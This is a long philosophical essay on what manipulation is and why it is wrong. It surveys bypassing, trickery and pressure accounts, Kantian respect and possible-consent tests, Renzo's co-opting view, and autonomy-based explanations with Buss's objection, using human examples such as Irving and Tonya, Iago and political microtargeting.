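# Why manipulation is wrong: respect, autonomy, harm and their rivals

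## What is manipulation, and what must an explanation of its wrongness explain?

Manipulation is, roughly, a way of changing what people believe, feel or do that relies neither on force nor on honest argument. Parents and children do it to each other, and some advertisers and politicians do it as part of their work. The word comes from the Latin for "hand" and still has a physical sense, as when a doctor manipulates a fracture. According to the philosopher Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, the newer psychological sense was first recorded in English in 1828, and philosophers began publishing papers on it only in the 1970s. Most people think that manipulation is usually wrong, but philosophers disagree about why. Some hold that it fails to respect people as beings who can think and decide. Some hold that it damages autonomy, meaning a person's ability to govern her life by her own values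 and decisions, and others point to the harm it does. Other explanations appeal to corrupted reasoning, to the manipulator's power over the other person, or to the manipulator's character.

An example helps. Tonya plans to do one thing and Irving wants her to do another. He has given her his reasons and they have not moved her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in its March 2026 revision, lists ten things he might try next, short of force. He could exaggerate the advantages of the option he favours. He could make her feel guilty for preferring her own. He could nag her until she gives in, or let her see that he will sulk and withdraw his friendship if she doesn't. Irving is then the manipulator and Tonya the target. Some of these cases depend on details: if Tonya's plan is seriously immoral, making her feel guilty about it may not be manipulation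 at all. (In debates about free will the same word stands for something far more drastic, the reprogramming of a whole mind. Irving's methods are the everyday kind.)

Philosophers usually place manipulation somewhere between rational persuasion and coercion. Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, illustrates these two ends with a woman called Valerie. Coercion is influence by force, or by a threat that leaves no reasonable alternative, as when a robber tells her "your money or your life". Rational persuasion is influence by what one takes to be good reasons and true information, as when a charity worker asks her for a donation and explains why he thinks she ought to help people in need. But plenty of influence that is neither persuasion nor coercion is innocent, so falling between the two isn't enough to make influence manipulative. For example, a man who wears cologne on a date hopes to attract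 his companion without any reasoning on her part, and few people would call him a manipulator.

That leaves two questions. Which influences are manipulative? And why are they wrong, when they are wrong?

### Bypassing, trickery and pressure

On one family of accounts, manipulation bypasses the target's reason. The clearest example is an imaginary subliminal message that makes people buy a Coke without weighing whether they want one. Real subliminal advertising almost certainly does not work that well. If bypassing has to be so complete, none of Irving's tactics count, because Tonya keeps deliberating through all of them. Many defenders therefore settle for something weaker. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, in 2019, defined manipulation as hidden influence, which the target does not notice and could not easily notice. This would cover a surgeon who quotes a 90 per cent survival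 rate rather than a 10 per cent death rate because he knows that more patients agree when they hear it that way. It does not cover nagging, since a teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the method nor the aim. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, add that people complain about advertisements they can plainly see are manipulative. If manipulation were hidden by definition, these people would be misunderstanding the word, and they don't seem to be.

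Trickery accounts extend the idea of deception. They hold that a manipulator gets the target into a faulty state of mind, and that a false belief is only one kind of fault. Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that beliefs, desires and emotions each have their own standards: a belief ought to be true, an emotion ought to suit the situation, and attention ought to go to what matters for the choice. Shakespeare's Iago fits this account, since he fills Othello with false beliefs and groundless jealousy. The manipulator doesn't have to lie. Cohen imagines someone who wants a colleague to be furious with a particular person. He describes a blunder in a way that lets the colleague blame that person, then names the real culprit a few sentences later. Everything he says is true, but the anger does not quite go away. Cohen offers this as manipulation without deception, though a trickery account can still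 cover it because the anger is misplaced. Peer pressure is harder for these accounts to explain. Friends who want a boy to smoke may tell him nothing false, and he is right to believe that they will think less of him if he refuses.

Peer pressure is the natural starting point for pressure accounts. The manipulator makes refusal worse for the other person, but not so much worse that the pressure becomes coercion. In their 1986 book on informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if the patient does not take a drug. The patient remains unconvinced but feels intimidated, and takes it. In an example Cohen borrows from Anne Barnhill, one parent wants to go on a camping trip and the other doesn't. During the discussion, the first calls out to the children, "Who wants to go camping?" They cheer, and the other parent now judges,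 correctly, that going is better than disappointing them.

Pressure does not explain every case of manipulation, though. Someone who mentions one option first, knowing that the order affects what people choose, puts nobody under pressure. The amount of pressure also does not separate manipulation from coercion very well. Cohen compares a gang member who threatens to beat you up unless you hand over your shoes with a rich man who likes toying with people and offers you a million dollars for the shoes. The offer may be harder to resist, but we call only the threat coercive. Most writers on pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation among others.

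Several philosophers have defined manipulation, roughly, as either trickery or pressure. This definition doesn't explain why such different tactics belong under one heading. Noggle has more recently tried to unite them with his Mistake Account, which holds that both work through a mistake by the target. Cohen doubts that any definition will work and treats manipulation as a cluster concept, whose cases resemble the clear examples more or less closely.

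Some manipulation may fit none of these accounts. Cohen discusses a case of Moti Gorin's in which a man named Jacques believes that life is worth living only if God exists. His cousin James, who stands to inherit, looks for the strongest arguments against God's existence and presents them to him. Jacques thinks them over, accepts them and kills himself. James has relied on his cousin's reason rather than bypassing it. The arguments may be good, and James has attached no penalty to rejecting them. A defender of the trickery account could reply that James hides his motive, or could deny that this is manipulation and call it something worse. Both replies are somewhat plausible, but the case makes it risky to assume that a manipulator always damages the target's thinking.

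### How the definition bears on the moral question

These disputes matter because how we define manipulation limits how we can explain why it is wrong. If manipulation is every influence other than rational persuasion and coercion, and manipulation is always wrong, then it is wrong to wear cologne on a date or to smile at a clerk in the hope of better service. Hardly anyone will accept that, so either the definition or the moral claim has to change.

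A definition of manipulation can also suggest where to look for its wrongness. If manipulation is akin to deception, it may well be wrong for the same reasons. Philosophers who think manipulators bypass reason tend to focus on the target's rational agency, her capacity to recognise reasons and to decide and act on them. Those who think first of nagging and sulking may focus more on what people owe each other as friends or partners. Jongepier and Klenk go further, arguing that if no element is common to all manipulation, no single moral reason can count against all of it. That seems a little hasty. Burglary and fraud work differently, but both are wrong at least partly because the victim never validly agreed to part with the goods. Guilt trips and flattery might also share a moral fault, even if no definition covers both.

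Most philosophers avoid a "moralised" definition of manipulation, which would make it wrongful influence other than coercion, much as murder is wrongful homicide. Allen Wood gave an influential reason for this in 2014, in a passage that both the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and Cohen quote. He argued that a moral argument should point to "objective facts about a situation" that give us reason to condemn it. A word that already contains the condemnation can't provide that reason. Jongepier and Klenk illustrate this with the answer that social media is wrong because it can be manipulative. If "manipulative" just meant "influencing people wrongly", this seemingly informative answer would come close to saying that social media is wrong because it is wrong.

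Wood also describes a case in which manipulation does not seem wrong at all. A politician silences a heckler by skilful manipulation when he could have called security to drag the man out, and we might well admire him for it. Defenders of a moralised definition can answer that the politician still did something wrong, though less wrong than the alternative. The example does not refute them, but they then have to explain what was wrong with the manipulation.

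A definition of manipulation can mention things we already have reason to dislike without being moralised. Defining manipulation as trickery, for example, helps to explain the word's bad reputation but leaves open whether a given piece of trickery is wrong on balance. Cohen looks for a purely descriptive account first, and considers a moralised one only if that search fails.

### Wronging, harming and how wrong

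To wrong someone is to give them a moral complaint. To harm them is to make them worse off. The two often go together, but a baker who opens a better shop across the street may ruin the old baker's trade without wronging her. For a possible case of wronging without harm, Greenspan turns to Tom Sawyer, who gets his friends to whitewash a fence for him and even to pay for the chance. Greenspan sees no harm in the outcome, and does not think that Tom has misled them, in the usual sense, about the work they are doing. If the friends have a complaint all the same, it can't be that Tom left them worse off. (Some acts are wrong without wronging anybody, such as felling an ancient tree for fun.)

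Harm also complicates the examples. When a salesman manipulates a widow out of her savings, the loss is bad however he caused it. Gibert (2023), in *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, therefore distinguishes the claim that an act of manipulation is wrong because it is manipulative from the claim that it is wrong because of its other bad effects. Much of the philosophical dispute is over whether the manipulation would still be wrong if the widow lost nothing, and if so, why.

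Philosophers also disagree about how wrong manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests this by changing the story of Irving and Tonya. In the new version, Tonya is a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving is an FBI interrogator who could manipulate her into revealing where it is.

- If manipulation is *absolutely* wrong, Irving must not do it, whatever happens to the city.
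- If it is *pro tanto* wrong, it is always wrong to some extent, but the lives at stake can outweigh the wrong.
- If it is *prima facie* wrong, there is only a presumption against it. Some circumstances cancel the presumption, and then there is no wrong left to outweigh.

Both of the milder views permit Irving to go ahead, but they have different implications if he has another way to learn the location that is just as quick and sure and involves no manipulation or anything comparably bad. If manipulation is pro tanto wrong, he has a moral reason to use that other way. If it is prima facie wrong and the bomb has cancelled the presumption, he has no such reason. The two views can also be combined. Marcia Baron has defended a view of this sort, on which the presumption sometimes lapses entirely, as it plausibly does for misdirection in sport or a tear-jerking scene in a play. Where the presumption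 stands, the wrong is real but other considerations can still outweigh it.

Philosophers use "prima facie" in different senses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), W. D. Ross, the British moral philosopher who made "prima facie duty" a standard phrase, meant a real consideration for or against an act, to weigh against others, rather than a duty that might vanish on inspection. Such a consideration is also called pro tanto. Todd uses "prima facie wrong" for an act that is permissible only if the person has an excuse or a justification, which leaves open whether a justification outweighs the wrong or removes it.

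### What a good explanation has to do

A satisfactory explanation should cover both trickery and pressure. An account of what is wrong with Iago's lies may not apply to the parent who called out to the children, since everyone in that kitchen knew what was going on. A philosopher could reasonably accept this and explain each tactic separately, but that would mean giving up the idea that manipulation is a wrong in its own right.

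The explanation should also not count innocent influence as wrong. If manipulation is wrong because it moves people by something other than reasons, then the man who wears cologne on a date and the candidate who wears a good suit to an interview also do wrong. Todd suggests that the cologne might be different because it exploits no special knowledge of the other person's psychology, or because people who agree to a date know, or should know, that this sort of thing happens. Each suggestion points towards a different view of what makes manipulation wrong when it is wrong.

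An explanation of why manipulation is wrong must also identify who has a complaint. Iago's scheme ends with Othello killing Desdemona, and nobody in the play has more to complain of than she does. But Iago manipulated Othello, and Othello seems to have a grievance of his own that is not simply a share in hers. An explanation based on the damage, or on Iago's wickedness, must still account for that grievance.

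The hardest cases to explain are those in which manipulation helps the person manipulated. Suppose Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into sticking to her decision. She is better off, and the decision was hers to begin with. Few people would think he acted wrongly on balance, but many would still say it would have been better if he had found another way. Anyone who explains why manipulation is wrong must either identify what these people are objecting to or persuade them that there is nothing to object to.

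## Does manipulation fail to respect people as rational agents?

Perhaps people object because Irving handled Tonya when he could have talked to her. He wanted the best for her, but he chose his words to produce the right behaviour. On this view, manipulation is wrong because people can think for themselves and we owe it to them to treat them as people who can. The idea goes back to Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, and still has many defenders. In *Evaluating Manipulation*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2025) gives it as one of two reasons manipulation is wrong, saying that manipulation, like lying, deprives people of agency and insults their dignity.

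In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant held that we must treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, never merely as a means but always at the same time as an end. By "humanity" he meant roughly what philosophers now call rational agency. The word "merely" is important because people use each other as means all the time, usually without anyone minding. A passenger uses the bus driver to get to work. Jongepier and Wieland, in a chapter of *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), mention lost hikers who follow a stranger down a mountain without asking her. The hikers use her, but it would be odd to say that they wrong her.

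Applied to manipulation, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A person can recognise reasons, make up her mind in the light of them and act on her decision.
2. Someone who wants her to do something can respect that capacity by telling her what he thinks speaks for it and accepting that she may say no.
3. A manipulator does something else. He picks whatever will produce the behaviour, and her own judgment matters to him only as something that may help or get in the way.
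4. So he uses her merely as a means, and this wrongs her, whatever comes of it.

The philosopher Thomas Hill found the second step in Kant's discussion of respect. In a 1980 passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Hill took Kant's duty to respect others to mean that we should reason with them and not manipulate them by "nonrational techniques".

In a 1995 essay on politics, Claudia Mills gave the best-known support for the third step. She wrote that a manipulator is interested in reasons only as "causal levers". He asks whether an argument will work on this person, and a bad argument may work better than a good one. Suppose Irving tells Tonya that a flat gets the morning sun. He might use the same words whether he is trying to persuade her or manipulating her. If he is trying to persuade her, he mentions the sun because he thinks it is a reason to take the flat, and he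 will drop the point when he learns that she works nights and sleeps until noon. If he is manipulating her, he will keep mentioning it as long as it makes her more likely to sign.

This still leaves "merely as a means" rather vague. Philosophers have tried to make it more precise, and their proposals sometimes differ on which acts are wrong.

### Methods the target could not agree to

In Kant's example of a false promise, a man borrows money and promises to pay it back, though he doesn't intend to. The lender, Kant says, "cannot possibly agree to my way of behaving toward him". Onora O'Neill and Christine Korsgaard, two leading interpreters of Kant, developed this remark into what we can call the possible-consent test: you use someone merely as a means if you involve her in a plan that she could not agree to. Even a lender who would gladly have given the man the money as a gift can't agree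 to his false promise, because once she knows it is false, she no longer relies on it and the plan fails.

A guilt trip shows how the test applies to manipulation. Tonya has booked a weekend away, and Irving wants her to stay and help him move house. He could easily find someone else and doesn't really think she owes him the weekend, but he knows she is prone to guilt. He reminds her of the night he sat with her in hospital and says he would never have gone away that week. Then he tells her not to worry, because he'll manage the sofa somehow. Tonya cancels her trip.

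Suppose Irving had first told Tonya that he would bring up the hospital to make her feel, wrongly, that she owed him the weekend. Most likely the guilt would not have worked, and she would have been annoyed instead. His method depends on her not seeing it for what it is, so she could not have agreed to it. If he instead planned to say simply that he would love her help and would be disappointed if she went, he could tell her so in advance without weakening the appeal. Dowding and Oprea, in *Manipulation in Politics and Public Policy* (2024), use a "hypothetical disclosure test" to measure *how* manipulative an influence is. Something similar seems right here, since disclosure would weaken some methods much more than others.

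The test needs some repairs. Surprise parties also depend on keeping someone uninformed, and they are usually fine. Jongepier and Wieland suggest that we needn't ask for consent when it is obvious enough that the person would give it. That is sensible, but it makes the test depend partly on what she *would* agree to, not only on what she could. They also see a problem in Korsgaard's version, on which you use someone merely as a means if you prevent her from choosing whether to contribute to your end, because sometimes a third party prevents the choice. If Irving's sister had worked on Tonya's conscience and Irving had merely found out and handed Tonya a box, he would not have prevented her from choosing anything, but he would still be taking advantage of her.

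### Reason turned against itself

Massimo Renzo gives a different account in "Why Manipulation Is Wrong" (*Political Philosophy*, 2025). He starts from the observation that most manipulators need their target's mind to work well. In the passages that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he says that in manipulation our practical agency is "coopted by the manipulator and turned against itself". The manipulator deliberately interferes with the target's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. Either way, the manipulator uses her ability to make decisions to serve his own ends.

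In an earlier paper about war, Renzo (2021) describes governments that want a war for financial or strategic gain and present it as a defence against a mortal threat. The citizens are right to care about their safety, and quite possibly they reason well from what they have heard, as the government needs them to.

The same is true of the guilt trip. Tonya considers what she owes to people, weighs it against what she wants and acts accordingly, as a decent person does. Irving exaggerates what she owes him and relies on her to reason as she usually would. A guilt trip would not work on somebody without a conscience. Part of the sting of discovering it afterwards may be that he used one of her better qualities to get his sofa moved.

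The two accounts agree about this case, but they differ if Tonya recognizes that Irving is guilt-tripping her and cancels the weekend anyway, as plenty of people would. Because the method works even when she recognizes it, it is no longer clear that she couldn't have agreed to it. Renzo's account still applies, because she feels more guilt than she has reason to feel, acts on it, and does so because Irving meant her to. But if she really did owe him the weekend and had forgotten, reminding her of the hospital would *help* her respond to her reasons. Irving would then have done nothing wrong on either account, which also seems right.

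### Wrong without damage

The main attraction of this whole approach is that it can explain why manipulation is wrong when nobody is worse off. Suppose it rains all weekend and Tonya's friends come home with food poisoning. She was lucky to stay, but her complaint against Irving is the same as before. Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) includes a story about B. F. Skinner, the psychologist famous for conditioning animals. His students supposedly agreed to pay attention only when he took a step towards the door, and before long he was lecturing from the hallway. It probably did him no harm at all. But the students treated their teacher as he treated pigeons, and they could hardly have asked him first. (The story fits the possible-consent test better than it fits Renzo's account. If the conditioning worked without any thought on Skinner's part, it is hard to say that the students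 exploited his reasoning.)

Manipulation can also be wrong when it fails. Suppose Tonya sees through the guilt trip and goes away for the weekend. Her reasoning and autonomy are undamaged, but she may well think less of Irving. The possible-consent test explains this easily, because the fault lies in Irving's plan, which he had whether or not it worked. Renzo has to add something, because Irving co-opted nothing. Presumably he can say that trying to manipulate someone is disrespectful, much as trying to pick someone's pocket is wrong.

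The approach also explains why Othello has a grievance of his own. Iago used Othello's love, his ability to draw conclusions from evidence and his sense of honour to bring about something Othello would have loathed. Renzo extends the account to manipulation for the target's own good, arguing that the manipulator still imposes an end on her. In another 2025 paper, in *Free & Equal*, he defends the link between manipulation and impaired reasoning against rivals such as Gibert.

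### Feelings

Kant has a rather unemotional conception of reason. If respecting people means appealing only to that kind of reason, then moving them by their feelings is disrespectful, and so is a good deal of ordinary moral talk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of graphic pictures of what smoking does to people, which may tell a smoker nothing new. Even the Golden Rule works partly by getting people to imagine how they would feel if they were treated the same way.

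The natural reply is to keep Kant's rule but reject his psychology. Miranda Fricker, whom Jongepier and Wieland quote with approval, thinks we can borrow the idea of treating people as full human beings without the rest of Kant's system. We can then say that feelings are often a way of responding to reasons. Lung cancer is frightening, and a smoker who looks at a picture of it and feels nothing has not fully appreciated the danger.

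But this reply requires us to know which emotional appeals engage a person's reason, and that is close to what we wanted the theory to tell us. The two accounts give some help. A health ministry could print "this picture is meant to frighten you" under the photograph, and it would still frighten people. Irving could not have disclosed his aim and still succeeded. The smoker's fear also fits the danger, while Tonya's guilt is out of proportion to her debt. Neither test is precise, since people disagree about how much fear or guilt a situation calls for, but they sort the clear cases correctly.

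### Good arguments

Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, makes a more serious objection. He uses a series of cases to try to refute the common view that manipulators always bypass or subvert their target's rational capacities.

A presidential candidate who doubts that God exists quotes Scripture at his rallies to win over religious conservatives. He is counting on them to infer that he is like them, so he has not bypassed their reasoning. One might reply that he subverts it by giving them something false to reason from. Gorin therefore turns to manipulators who tell the truth. One is James, discussed earlier, who drives his cousin to suicide with the best arguments against God's existence. Someone might still say that James exploits his cousin's mistaken belief that life without God is not worth living.

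So Gorin removes the mistake as well. In a case he calls "Trust Me", a man plans to tell a woman an outrageous lie in two months' time. To make sure she will believe it, he spends the two months giving her sensible advice, sound arguments and facts that are easy to check. Then he has to leave the country for good and never tells the lie. All her beliefs in those two months were well founded, and she even had good reason to trust him. Yet if she later read his diary, she could fairly say that he had been manipulating her.

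This is a problem for Mills, who says both that manipulators care only about whether a reason works and that they pass off bad reasons as good ones. As Gorin points out, these claims don't fit together very well, because someone who cares only about what works will use a good reason whenever it works best. It is also a problem for Renzo, who agrees with Gorin that manipulators make use of their target's rational capacities but thinks they do so to make her fall short, since the target in "Trust Me" doesn't fall short of anything.

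I think the best reply keeps the first half of what Mills says and drops the second. The man chose true statements because they would soften the woman up, and he would have chosen false ones if those had worked better. The possible-consent test gives the same result, since he could not have told her what the advice was for. The test also covers Gorin's last case, in which a candidate called Green cares only about global warming. She takes up whatever other policies are popular, argues well for them, and wins, though most of her voters oppose her climate policy. Even if the popular policies were the right ones, Green could not have told the voters that she took them up to get elected.

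One objection to this reply is that teachers and barristers also choose the arguments that will get through to their audience, and we don't usually think they treat anyone as a machine. One can answer that a good teacher chooses among explanations she believes to be sound, and that her pupils know what she is doing. A barrister may not believe her own case, but the jury also knows what she is doing. If that is right, the openness of the arrangement matters more than the quality of the arguments.

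### Pressure in the open

Open pressure is an awkward case for the possible-consent test because it hides nothing. A teenager who wants a new phone can announce that he will ask every day until his parents give in, and the announcement may even improve his chances. His parents could agree to this method, in the sense that it still works when they know about it. If passing the test is enough to avoid using people merely as a means, he does not use his parents that way.

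Renzo's account does a little better with nagging. A parent who gives in at the end of a long day may be acting against her own better judgment, and then the teenager has succeeded in making her fall short. But when one parent called out "Who wants to go camping?", the other responded perfectly well to the reasons, and the trouble was that the question had created new ones.

Jongepier and Wieland adopt a more promising reply from Pauline Kleingeld's 2020 interpretation of Kant. On her view, you use someone merely as a means if you don't, as a matter of moral principle, make your use of her conditional on her genuine consent. The test is whether you would stop if she said no. The parent who called the children was making sure that a "no" would not count. The teenager has heard "no" several times and treats it as a reason to try again. A plumber who refuses to come unless you pay him also makes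 it hard to turn him down, but he would accept a "no", so on this view he doesn't use you merely as a means.

Emotional blackmail is harder to explain as a failure to respect someone's rational agency. If Irving tells Tonya that he will end their friendship unless she stays for the weekend, he seems to be offering terms, as the plumber does, and he may be ready for her to refuse them. Friendship probably shouldn't be bargained over in this way, but that objection is about what friends owe each other and has little to do with rational agency. Disrespect explains what is wrong with trickery much better than it explains what is wrong with pressure.

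### Microtargeted voters

Jongepier and Wieland use Kleingeld's account to criticise political microtargeting, in which a party collects data about individual voters and sends each one a message tailored to that data. They describe a 2020 experiment by Zarouali and colleagues, who inferred from samples of people's writing whether they were introverts or extraverts and then showed them invented political advertisements. Introverts responded more strongly to the message that the country's safety was at stake, and extraverts to the message that the country was safer than ever.

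A party that sends out both messages must be misleading somebody. A party may also mislead without saying anything false. A politician could tell Alice, who dislikes immigrants, that he will limit immigration, and tell Bob that he will fight discrimination against immigrants at work. He might intend to do both, but neither voter can tell which he would put first. Jongepier and Wieland conclude that such a party wants people's votes without caring whether they really agree to give them, as citizens who can make up their own minds. On this view, the party uses people merely as a means even if its advertisements don't change a single vote, which is useful because it is hard to establish how much microtargeting affects elections. Jongepier and Wieland don't think all microtargeting is wrong. A party could in principle use it to tell people about policies that matter to them, but they doubt many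 parties will, and they think a ban would not be an overreaction.

It would be circular to say that manipulation is wrong because the target has not genuinely consented, and that her consent is not genuine because someone manipulated her. Jongepier and Wieland try to avoid this by basing their account entirely on the manipulator's failure to care about consent, which they describe without mentioning manipulation. Their examples include ignoring someone, keeping her uninformed, making it harder for her to protest, pressuring her and tricking her. "Tricking" perhaps brings back some of what they wanted to explain, but the other examples do not.

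Jongepier and Wieland also discuss a deeper worry, that what makes the treatment wrong may not depend on consent. If you ask the first woman who walks into a meeting whether she would mind making the coffee, you wrong her by asking, even if you sincerely want to know the answer. Some ways of treating people may be wrong in the same way, before the question of consent comes up. They admit that they don't entirely agree with each other about how to respond. One could say that microtargeting is simply not how you treat people, but then one has to explain why not, which is hard to do without returning to what those people would or wouldn't agree to.

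## Does manipulation damage autonomy?

Sunstein objects that manipulation fails to respect people's autonomy and insults their dignity. But manipulation can insult someone without damaging their autonomy. Irving's guilt trip would insult Tonya even if it failed and she ran her life just as before. Anyone who claims that manipulation damages autonomy must therefore show how it made the target's self-government worse.

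The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* traces the idea to ancient Greece, where people applied it to self-governing city-states. A city can lose its self-government to an invading army or to a neighbour who secretly bribes its council. Philosophers disagree about what a person needs in order to govern herself, so they also disagree about what she loses when someone manipulates her.

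### Three conceptions of autonomy

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the political philosopher Joseph Raz gave three conditions for an autonomous life. A person needs the mental abilities to make plans and carry them out, an adequate range of options, and independence, meaning that nobody coerces or manipulates her. Irving could damage any of the three. If he makes Tonya doubt her own judgment so that she will rely on his, she may soon find it hard to plan anything alone. If he threatens to end the friendship, she can no longer go away and keep her friend. But Raz thought that manipulation typically leaves a person's options as they were and instead distorts the way she reaches decisions, forms preferences and takes up goals. She loses her independence because somebody else now directs her will.

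Saying that manipulation is bad because it takes away independence explains nothing if independence just means freedom from coercion and manipulation. The explanation has to come from the claim that manipulation distorts decisions, and for that we need some idea of an undistorted decision. Raz also objected to manipulation because he thought it had come to express contempt for people, whatever it did to them on a particular occasion. On this view, a manipulator could insult someone's autonomy while barely reducing it.

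Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin looked for a standard of autonomy in the person's own psychology. In 1971 Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their desires. A smoker, for example, can want a cigarette and also want to be rid of the craving. On the view that developed from this, a person governs herself when she acts on desires she endorses on reflection, so a manipulator damages her autonomy by getting her to act on a desire she would rather not have. For example, someone might goad a friend into buying an expensive round of drinks by calling him stingy, and the friend might despise himself for caring.

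A more thorough manipulator could also change what the person endorses. Martin and Strudler (2012), in *Much Ado About Truth*, imagine that you love dogs and your spouse, a brilliant neuroscientist, hates them. She secretly implants just enough new desires to make you wholeheartedly give your schnauzer to the pound. The new desires fit well with your others, so you have no obvious basis for disowning them. Yet if you learned where they came from, you would probably feel estranged from them and not know which choice was really yours. Dworkin dealt with such cases by requiring the endorsement itself to be independent, which rules out endorsement that others have produced by manipulation or deception. That requirement handles the dog case sensibly, but it brings back the problem with Raz's third condition.

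John Christman's 1991 account avoids this by looking at how a desire developed. Roughly, a desire is a person's own if she did not resist the process that produced it, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to it, provided she could reflect on it clearly and without deceiving herself. The dog lover would certainly have resisted. Christman's condition also covers slower and more ordinary cases, such as a man who no longer wants to see his friends because his brother has spent years disparaging them. The condition works less well when the manipulator leaves the target's desires alone. Iago, for example, lied to Othello about whether his wife was faithful, but Othello already wanted a faithful wife.

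Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, who define manipulation as hidden influence, explain the loss differently. They think that we govern ourselves by acting for reasons we can recognise as our own, and that we can't weigh or discount an influence we don't notice. The patient who hears about the 90 per cent survival rate thinks she is responding to the risk, but she is partly responding to the surgeon's choice of words, and she can't correct for that because she doesn't know about it. This account explains well what she loses when the influence is hidden.

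### Buss's objection

In 2005 Sarah Buss argued that the whole approach is mistaken. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, she wrote that our obligation not to manipulate or deceive each other has "relatively little to do with the value of autonomy". She had two arguments. Martin and Strudler, who disagree with her, set out the first as it applies to deception:

1. A person acts autonomously if she makes the choice that she sees as justified in the circumstances.
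2. Deception does not prevent her from making such a choice.
3. So deception does not undermine her autonomy, and whatever is wrong with it must be something else.

Buss says much the same about manipulation, which typically relies on the target to make up her own mind. Her example comes from Kierkegaard's *Diary of the Seducer* (1843). Johannes makes Cordelia fall in love with him by misleading her about his feelings and their future, and leaves her once he has succeeded. But Cordelia thinks about what she is doing and commits herself freely, as far as she can tell. Johannes did cause her to want him, but Buss replies that everyone who falls in love does so under someone's influence, and if an outside cause were enough to rule out autonomy, hardly anybody would ever have acted autonomously.

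Buss's second argument is that someone who governs her own life would not always refuse to let others manipulate her, so manipulation does not always go against her will, even in some deeper sense. She calls manipulation and deception "pervasive forms of human interaction which are often quite benign and even valuable", and her main example is courtship. People who are falling in love hide how keen they are, arrange to look their best and let the other person wonder a little. Few of us would prefer a suitor who gave a full and accurate account of himself on the first evening. If a self-governing person can welcome this, then her autonomy gives her no general reason to object to manipulation.

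In 2014, Todd Long made an argument similar to Buss's first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he is also one of the few philosophers who have explored how everyday manipulation relates to the reprogramming of whole minds discussed in debates about free will. The comparison seems to favour Buss. Someone reprogrammed with a stranger's values has arguably lost the power to decide for himself, but Cordelia still has her own values and judgment, and Johannes changed only the information she had to go on.

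### False beliefs and betrayed trust

Suppose a woman wants to help flood victims and gives £500 to a man who is only pretending to collect for them. She thought her choice was justified and acted on values that were entirely her own, but she helped a crook instead of the victims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that defenders of autonomy should answer Buss by arguing that false beliefs make a person less able to achieve the ends she has chosen, even if they leave her values and reasoning intact, and that this is plausibly a loss of some kind of autonomy.

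Martin and Strudler turn this thought into a principle. The more deeply someone is mistaken about the facts behind her choice, the less the choice expresses her autonomy, unless the mistake is her own fault or part of a reasonable gamble. Columbus knew that he might not reach India, so finding something else in the way did not reduce his autonomy. If he had sailed on an astrologer's advice and ignored better evidence, the mistake would have been his own fault, and the choice would still have expressed his autonomy. Cordelia was not at fault, and although love is always a gamble, Johannes misled her about the stakes.

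The principle applies to innocent mistakes too. Martin and Strudler accept this, and imagine someone whose brain accidentally ends up in a vat and who keeps "choosing" pancakes that do not exist. By the same reasoning, a misprinted map could reduce a traveller's autonomy as much as a lying guide. Someone who thinks manipulation is wrong because of the damage can accept this, since a fall can break a leg as badly as an attacker can, though only the attacker wrongs anybody. But it would mean that manipulation does no special kind of damage to autonomy.

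In their other argument, Martin and Strudler identify something that a misprinted map cannot do. By coming to trust Johannes, Cordelia let him settle what she would believe about him, which gave him control over part of her decision. He used that control against her. This describes well what goes wrong when a friend or lover manipulates us, but it applies less well to a salesman whose patter works on a customer who never trusted him.

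Neither argument accounts for open pressure. The parent who gave in about the camping trip had all the facts right and had not misplaced any trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy proposes that pressure reduces autonomy even when it falls short of coercion. But almost every choice has drawbacks that put some pressure on the person choosing, as a plumber's bill does on a householder. We would need to know which pressures interfere with a person's self-government and which are simply part of her situation.

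A simpler answer to Buss's point about courtship is that the manipulation people welcome is not the wrongful kind. Martin and Strudler try to explain what makes it innocent. In their example, a soldier coming home from Iraq wants to surprise her husband, and a friend gets him to the airport by pretending to need his help. They think the friend does not violate the husband's autonomy, because he acts for the husband's sake, isn't trying to correct some defect in him, and secures a good that depends on the deception. They say the same of the friends in *Much Ado About Nothing*, who stage conversations for Benedick and Beatrice to overhear. Johannes does not meet these conditions, since he plans to withdraw his love as soon as he has won Cordelia's.

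This may be right, but it doesn't fit easily with their principle about mistakes. The husband drives to the airport under a false impression that is neither his fault nor a gamble, so his choice should express his autonomy less than an informed choice would. If nobody has wronged him, reduced autonomy is not enough to make manipulation wrong.

Autonomy may still matter in love affairs. In *Sexual liberalism and seduction*, Eric Cave appeals to autonomy and consistency to argue that some seductions are always presumptively wrong, even though they involve no force or fraud and don't exploit anyone's desperation. Greenspan, more cautiously, thinks autonomy puts important limits on how people in close relationships may treat each other but is not a central concern of those relationships. That seems true of most families, whose members put up with some cajoling and would find it odd to call every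 instance an attack on their independence.

### One decision and a whole life

Manipulation can also leave a person with more autonomy than she had before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that later opens up new careers for her and makes her better at examining her own values. Suppose she had planned to take an easier class, and the teacher played on her vanity by hinting that most of her year couldn't cope with the harder one. She made one decision partly because of his flattery, but she later has more options and better judgment, two of the things Raz says an autonomous life requires.

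If only the student's total autonomy over her life matters, the teacher did nothing wrong and may even deserve some credit. A defender of the autonomy explanation can accept this conclusion. But many people will think he should preferably have told her what the course could do for her, just as they think Irving should have found another way to keep Tonya from returning to her abusive partner. The encyclopedia suggests that the teacher's method was wrong to some extent because it reduced the student's autonomy in that one decision, but that he may have been justified on balance because it increased her autonomy overall.

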